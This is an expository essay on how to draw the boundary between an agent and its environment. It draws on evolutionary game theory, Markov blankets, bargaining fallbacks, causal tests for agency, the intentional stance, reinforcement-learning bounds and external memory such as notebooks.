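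Suppose two birds meet over food worth 4 units of reproductive success. "Hawks" fight until one is injured and loses 10 units. "Doves" threaten but retreat if attacked. A hawk that meets another hawk is equally likely to win 4 or lose 10, so it averages −3. A hawk takes all 4 units from a dove, a dove gets nothing from a hawk, and two doves get 2 each on average. If a fraction *h* of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 4 − 7*h* and a dove 2 − 2*h*. These are equal when *h* is 0.4. Below that fraction, hawks do better and become more common, and above it, doves do.

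This model does not specify who the players are. The average payoffs are the same whether 40% of the birds always fight and the rest never do, or every bird fights in 40% of its encounters. A modeller can describe the individual birds as players, but the birds do not select their strategies. Instead, the payoffs change how common each strategy is. Ross therefore treats the strategies as the players and the animals as the bodies that carry them out.

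Sometimes no single animal receives the payoff that explains its behaviour. Most species produce roughly equal numbers of males and females, and the biologist Ronald Fisher explained why in 1930. If a generation of 20 males and 80 females produces 160 young, the males average eight each and the females two, because each of the young has one father and one mother. A mother in the previous generation with ten sons would therefore average 80 grandchildren, and one with ten daughters would average 20. A tendency to produce sons spreads until males are no longer scarce. The mother has ten offspring either way, and the difference appears only among her grandchildren, so it is more natural to treat her lineage as the player than the mother.

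Lineages can fail at Hi-Lo because they cannot consider what would be best for all of them. Suppose animals inherit either High or Low and meet at random. High leaves more offspring only if more than a third of the population already plays it, the same threshold as for Ann's credence about Bob. Below that, High dies out and the population settles on Low, even though every animal would have done better if all had played High. A few High players can still take over if they live among their relatives. While High is rare, Low players get about 1 from each encounter, so High spreads if more than half of its players' encounters are with each other.

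## Is the boundary found in the world or chosen by the modeller?

In a model of hawks and doves, the players can be birds, strategies or lineages, and the payoffs do not determine which. Ross accepts this, since he regards an economic agent as a reference point that a modeller picks. Other researchers have instead started from a description of a system that does not mention agents, and looked for some feature of it that shows where an agent begins and ends.

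### Blankets

One candidate for the boundary is statistical separation. Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988, and *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a burglar alarm. The alarm detects movement, which may come from a burglar or the neighbour's cat, but a power surge can also set it off. A neighbour, Gloria, phones the owner when she hears it.

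Suppose Ann is away and wants to know whether anything moved in her house. The blanket of "movement" consists of its causes (the burglar and the cat), its effect (the alarm) and the other cause of that effect (the surge). Once Ann knows about all four, Gloria's call tells her nothing more. The surge belongs in the blanket because an alarm without a surge points to movement. In general, the Markov blanket of some variables *Z* is the smallest set *B* that makes *Z* independent of everything else:

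*P*(*Z* | *B* and everything else) = *P*(*Z* | *B*).

The neuroscientist Karl Friston used blankets to describe physical things. Under his free energy principle, as *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* explains it, any physical thing looks as if it infers what its surroundings are like. Its blanket separates it from those surroundings and also connects the two. The outside affects the inside through sensory states, and the inside affects the outside through active states. For Ann, the inside might be her brain, with her eyes and ears as sensory states and her muscles as active ones.

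Bruineberg and colleagues object that this mistakes a feature of a model for a physical border. They call Pearl's construct a Pearl blanket and the supposed border a Friston blanket. The burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge are the blanket of the movement in Ann's house, but they do not form a wall around it. If the modeller left power surges out of the network, the blanket would have only three members, although nothing in the house had changed. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that treating a blanket as the edge of an organism requires philosophical premises that the success of the mathematics does not supply.

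*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that there is only one construct, used in static inference in one case and in the mathematics of changing systems in the other. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) gives a milder response, accepting the distinction but placing the two readings on a continuum. That seems reasonable, because a boundary drawn by a modeller can still be more or less accurate, like a coastline on a map.

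Neither reply removes a more basic difficulty, which is that a blanket is defined relative to what it encloses. Suppose the outdoor temperature affects a thermometer, the thermometer affects Ann's eyes, and her eyes affect her belief about the frost. Her eyes are the blanket if the inside is her belief alone, but the thermometer is the blanket if the inside also includes her eyes. The statistics give a border for each inside, but the modeller has to choose the inside. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*, which defends the free energy principle, accepts that such borders are "essentially relative and variable" and that every organism has blankets within blankets. Spector and Graham (2022) add that the principle does not identify the variables a scientist needs to understand a brain, on either a fine or a coarse scale.

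It is also unclear which physical things have blankets. Suppose Ann and Bob sit in separate rooms and can communicate only through a whiteboard in the doorway. If Bob wiped the board an hour ago and both remember what was written on it, their thoughts are still correlated in a way that the blank board does not explain, so the board is not a blanket between them even though it is their only channel. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) raises a related problem for physical systems, where a lack of direct connection between inside and outside does not guarantee a blanket.

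*One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites a proof that nearly all systems with enough variables have "soft" Markov blankets, which allow some dependence between a system and its environment. But if nearly everything has a blanket, having one is not evidence that a system is an agent.

Both problems appeared in a simulation of chemicals that form self-copying spots. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) first tested thin borders. The flow of chemicals across a spot's edge accounted for about 38% of the linear dependence between inside and outside, but on a nonlinear measure, controlling for the flow made the dependence look larger. The concentration at the edge accounted for only about a fifth of the nonlinear dependence. A thick band around the spot did separate inside from outside, but a thick band around any other region would too, because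 chemicals spread only to neighbouring points.

Methods for finding Markov blankets may improve. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), for instance, lets the border move, so that it can follow a flame or an animal that constantly replaces its material. Even with a better method, somebody would still have to decide which of the many borders belong to agents.

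### What Ann can fall back on

Game theorists rarely ask where the boundaries between agents and their environments are. Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argues that this leaves a gap in bargaining theory. Critch uses "boundary" to mean something that separates a living system from its surroundings and is not just a matter of that system's opinion, something like a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard or a national border.

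The gap concerns what happens if talks fail. Suppose Ann and Bob can earn £100 by working together, and each one's utility is the money they get. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that Ann should get the amount *x* that maximises (*x* − *a*) × (100 − *x* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are Ann's and Bob's fallbacks, the amounts they would have without a deal. Each then gets their fallback plus half of what is left. If Ann could earn £20 alone by selling fruit from her garden and Bob could earn nothing, she gets £60 and he gets £40. But if Bob could climb into the garden and take the fruit, the fallbacks would be reversed, and she would get only £40. A fence that keeps Bob out is therefore worth £20 to Ann, even if he never tries to climb it.

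The two sides' utility functions do not determine which fallback applies, and even the zero on each scale is arbitrary. Critch suggests looking first for a physical barrier that already protects each side, then for a social convention that does, and then for a convention both would have accepted before knowing their own positions. In a comment on the post, Jan Kulveit objected that Friston and others had been studying the borders of living systems for years. Critch agreed but replied that the idea had not properly reached economics or game theory.

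Ann and Bob can find out whether a fence will keep people out, so this kind of border is less open to choice than a Markov blanket. However, it surrounds what someone can keep safe, which need not be a single decision-maker. Ann and Bob's garden has one fence whether they make decisions together or separately. Critch deliberately includes countries whose governments are too divided to behave like agents.

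### Moving the cheese

Researchers can look for a blanket just by observing a system. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that Friston blankets obscure the difference between observing a system and intervening in it. A second way to locate agents depends entirely on intervention.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

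Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Heading right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3, so a mouse that has learned the odds heads right. If the experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, the mouse should start heading left once it has had enough trials to notice. It should also learn to head left if the cheese keeps its original odds but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips with probability 0.75.

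Further experiments can identify the goal. If the experimenter delivers the cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice. Its position therefore mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

An ordinary thermostat fails the test. If somebody replaced the furnace with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on whenever the room got cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The same reasoning suggests that an animal with a fixed, inherited habit could fail the test even though its lineage passes.

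The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. In one common reinforcement learning design, a critic predicts the reward from each possible act, and an actor uses these predictions to choose an act. If the modeller includes the predictions, the test finds two agents, because the critic adjusts to make its predictions accurate and the actor adjusts to follow them. If the modeller includes only the act, its result and the reward, the test finds one agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate.

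Ann and Bob's bridge partnership can be divided in the same way. If the only goal in the model is the partnership's score, and both partners change their bidding when the scoring rules change, the method assigns all their bids to one agent. But suppose the model has separate variables for what winning is worth to Ann and to Bob. An experimenter could then pay Ann to lose. She would start bidding badly, while Bob would have no reason of his own to do so, and the method would find two agents.

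The method can also count one person as two agents. It does so if, for example, Ann's choice of breakfast affects nothing that her bidding at bridge affects. Kenton and colleagues make this simplifying assumption because no experiment on those variables could show whether one agent or two made the decisions.

Once the variables are settled, however, a modeller can be wrong about which parts of the system are agents. One tempting diagram of the actor and critic, for example, treats the actor as a mechanism rather than an agent. It wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence the reward, and experiments on the actor would expose the mistake.

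### A goal for every rock

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more relaxed test, under which a system is an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it is a good way to predict what it does. For example, someone can predict a chess computer's moves by studying its circuits, by studying how its designers meant it to work, or by asking what it would do if it wanted to win and knew the rules. Dennett called the last approach the intentional stance.

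McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give a mathematical version. They describe a system only by how it would respond to any series of inputs. An observer then attributes to it a belief about its environment and the goal of making some event happen at least once. The attribution is permissible if no other way of responding would give the system a better chance of success were that belief true. The belief need not match the real environment.

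This condition excludes no system, because every system has at least a trivial permissible attribution in which all behaviour is equally good. If the system's behaviour involves no randomness, an observer can also make its actual behaviour the only best choice by attributing to it the belief that doing anything else would make success impossible. For example, an observer could attribute to a rock rolling downhill the belief that it can succeed only by rolling exactly as it does.

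Ann and Bob's joint account failed the economists' consistency test, but it passes this one because the observer may also invent beliefs for the account. For example, the observer can attribute to it the belief that buying anything except one apple and two pears on Monday would be a disaster.

Even when the attributions are sensible, the same behaviour may fit different combinations of beliefs and goals. Suppose Ann's sister Carol lives in either Leeds or York. Ann thinks Leeds is 90% likely and wrote to her there yesterday. If Ann only wants at least one letter to arrive, she should write to York today, since another letter to Leeds would help only if the first one got lost. An observer who sees today's letter might instead conclude that Ann is sure Carol lives in York. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a system has no limits on its memory or reasoning, an observer can always update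 the beliefs attributed to it as if its goal had not yet been achieved, even when the system has no evidence of this. The result does not hold for every system with limited memory, and their counterexample is the absent-minded driver.

They acknowledge that they cannot yet rank the permissible attributions. Dennett's criterion, usefulness, does separate the extreme cases. "It keeps the room at 20 degrees" replaces a list of a thermostat's 720 hourly switch positions over a month, and also predicts the next month. The rock's supposed belief has to include every bounce, so it predicts nothing an observer hasn't already recorded.

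Dennett also thought that the useful patterns were real. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement in a stockbroker's office from physics alone. They would still miss something if they failed to see that many different movements would have counted as placing the same order. Who needs a prediction and what else they know affect how useful it is, but not whether it comes true.

### One button, two screens

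Jiang gives an example in which a modeller can move the boundary without changing the agent's behaviour. A program plays a game with a single button. Two screens, A and B, appear equally often, and pressing the button earns 1 on screen A and 0 on screen B. The program shrinks each screen before using it, which makes the two look the same, so it has a single estimate of the reward, fixed at 0.5. The modeller can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, which then has one situation with a random reward, or as part of the agent, which then faces two situations and fails to tell them apart.

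The program behaves identically in both descriptions and earns 0.5 on average. But the standard analysis guarantees it a return of at least

*v*\* − 2√(*C* × (*ε* + *ε*ₐ)),

where *v*\* is the best possible return, *ε* is the error from imperfect learning, *ε*ₐ is the average squared error of the best estimate available to the program, and *C* reflects how well its data cover the possible acts. Here *v*\* is 0.5, *C* is 1 and *ε* is 0. If the shrinking happens outside the agent, the estimate of 0.5 is exactly right and the guarantee is 0.5. If it happens inside, the estimate is wrong by 0.5 on each screen, so *ε*ₐ is 0.25 and the guarantee is 0.5 − 2 × √0.25 = −0.5. That is worse than useless, since no press of the button can earn less than 0.

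With more than one button, the best possible return can change too. Suppose the left button gives a reward of 1 on screen A and the right button gives a reward of 1 on screen B. An agent that receives the full screens could get 1 every time, while one that receives only the shrunken screens can expect 0.5. A modeller who moves the shrinking out of the agent therefore halves the standard for judging the program.

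The program's ordinary records may not be enough to check quantities like these. An experimenter might have to return the game to the same state several times, and what counts as the same state depends on the boundary. Restoring a copy of the computer's memory reproduces its pseudorandom numbers, while repeating the same screens and button presses does not. Jiang also shows that an expert whose boundary lets in more information than the learner's can be useless as a teacher. An expert who can see a coin will always call it correctly, but a learner who cannot see it gains nothing by copying the calls.

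Other results are the same under every boundary. One is the average return from a fixed way of playing, since anyone can estimate it by playing the game many times. Jiang also proves a new guarantee, which refers to the states only through the program's own estimates, averaged over the situations it meets. The estimate no longer has to be right in every state. It has to meet weaker conditions, mainly that it be right on average. An estimate of 0.5 meets them, so the program's guarantee is 0.5 wherever the modeller puts the shrinking. Jiang does not want researchers to abandon the older analysis, which is mathematically easier because it makes stronger assumptions.

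### Relative does not mean arbitrary

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends the case for choice from these calculations to agency itself. It starts from four conditions that a system must meet to count as an agent, and argues that checking any of them requires first making a decision that the system does not settle.

| Condition | What an observer has to decide first | Example |
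|---|---|---|
| It is separate from its surroundings | Where to draw the border | A person's stick may or may not count as part of the person |
| It is the source of its acts | Which causal variables to include | A wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it, but a bird flaps its own wings |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | A rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock |
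| It adapts | Which changes count as adapting | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule never changes |

Modellers still have to choose a boundary when they measure causes precisely. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, evolved simulated creatures that had to catch or avoid falling blocks, and calculated how much a creature's sensors and inner nodes each contributed to its movements. The inner nodes contributed a larger share in creatures with one sensor than in those with two. But the researchers had to label the sensors, motors and inner nodes before they could calculate these shares.

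What counts as an observation or an action may also change as an agent learns. A beginner on a bicycle observes whether she stays upright, but with practice, riding to the shop becomes an action she can choose. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the line can move in this way as the agent's control grows, which fits Spohn's view that control is relative to a model. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of which variables to act on as one of the things a program has to learn.

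Abel and colleagues argue persuasively that judgements about agency need a frame of reference. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but that does not follow. A passenger's speed depends on whether someone measures it from the train or from the platform, yet each measurement can be right or wrong, and a simple rule converts one into the other. There is no such rule for agency yet, and Abel and colleagues leave even the mathematical definition of a frame to future work. But Jiang's results show that some quantities stay the same when the frame changes, and Kenton's experiments can refute a claim about agents within a given frame.

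Some of the dependence arises only because moving the boundary changes which system is being described. A thermostat would not adapt to a cooler, but a thermostat together with its designers would. Both statements are true because they describe different systems. Abel and colleagues anticipate this point about borders and reply that the other three conditions also depend on a frame.

Goals are the harder case because two observers can attribute different goals to the same rock. They can still compare how well those goals predict what the rock does next. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as one possible principle for choosing frames, and a frame chosen that way would not be arbitrary. Once the modeller has chosen the variables and the purpose, the world determines how much dependence a boundary fails to block, whether the mouse turns round, and how much a program earns.

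### Folded pages and notebooks

When Ann puts down a book, she folds the corner of the page so that she doesn't have to remember the page number. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, call the folded page an artifact, meaning an observation that guarantees that a different observation came before it. Ann can see the folded corner only if she once saw that page unfolded. The paper proves that an agent can drop at least one observation from any history that contains an artifact and predict the next observation equally well.

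They also tested how much memory this saves. Simple learning programs had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, seeing only the squares around them. With the shortest path marked on the floor, programs with 16 adjustable numbers for each possible move earned more reward than programs with 64 on an unmarked floor. Without the marked path, programs with fewer than 256 could not reach the goal.

But a marked path is more like a signpost than a memory, because the programs did not make it and it contains information they never had. The more relevant experiment let each program leave its own fading trail. A program with 256 numbers per move and a trail did at least as well as a larger program without one, but the evidence for the next size up was weak. The effect therefore seems real but smaller when the agent has to make its own trail.

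The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar case about people in 1998. In their example, Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, and should count as part of his mind. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) reports two main objections: a close connection to something does not make it part of you, and the marks in a notebook are only "dead symbols".

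Harutyunyan and colleagues nevertheless think that agents partly build the situations they act in. Even expert Tetris players rotate a falling piece on the screen when they could do it in their heads. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that the pursuit of reward cannot fully explain such habits, because the benefit of tidying a desk or writing a note comes only later, and a learner may not connect it to the act. This is a good reason to expect that such habits are hard to learn from reward, but less convincing as evidence that they need a separate principle.

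Markov blankets don't settle whether Otto's notebook is part of him. *There is no “inference within a model”* argues that neither Pearl's kind nor Friston's is the right tool for deciding whether the mind stops at the skull. It is more informative to change something and see how Otto responds. If the museum moves and Otto hears about it, he will write down the new address and go there, so he and the notebook adapt as a pair, though the notebook alone does not. If somebody secretly changes the address in the notebook, he will go to the wrong place. A modeller has to call this a false memory if the notebook counts as part of Otto, or misleading evidence if it doesn't. Either model can predict where he will go.

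Couples also rely on each other to remember things, as they might rely on a notebook. Ann may never learn the PIN for the joint account because Bob knows it. A model could treat Bob as part of her memory, and on most days it would predict her behaviour well. But Bob, unlike a notebook, can refuse to tell her the PIN if he thinks she is about to spend too much.
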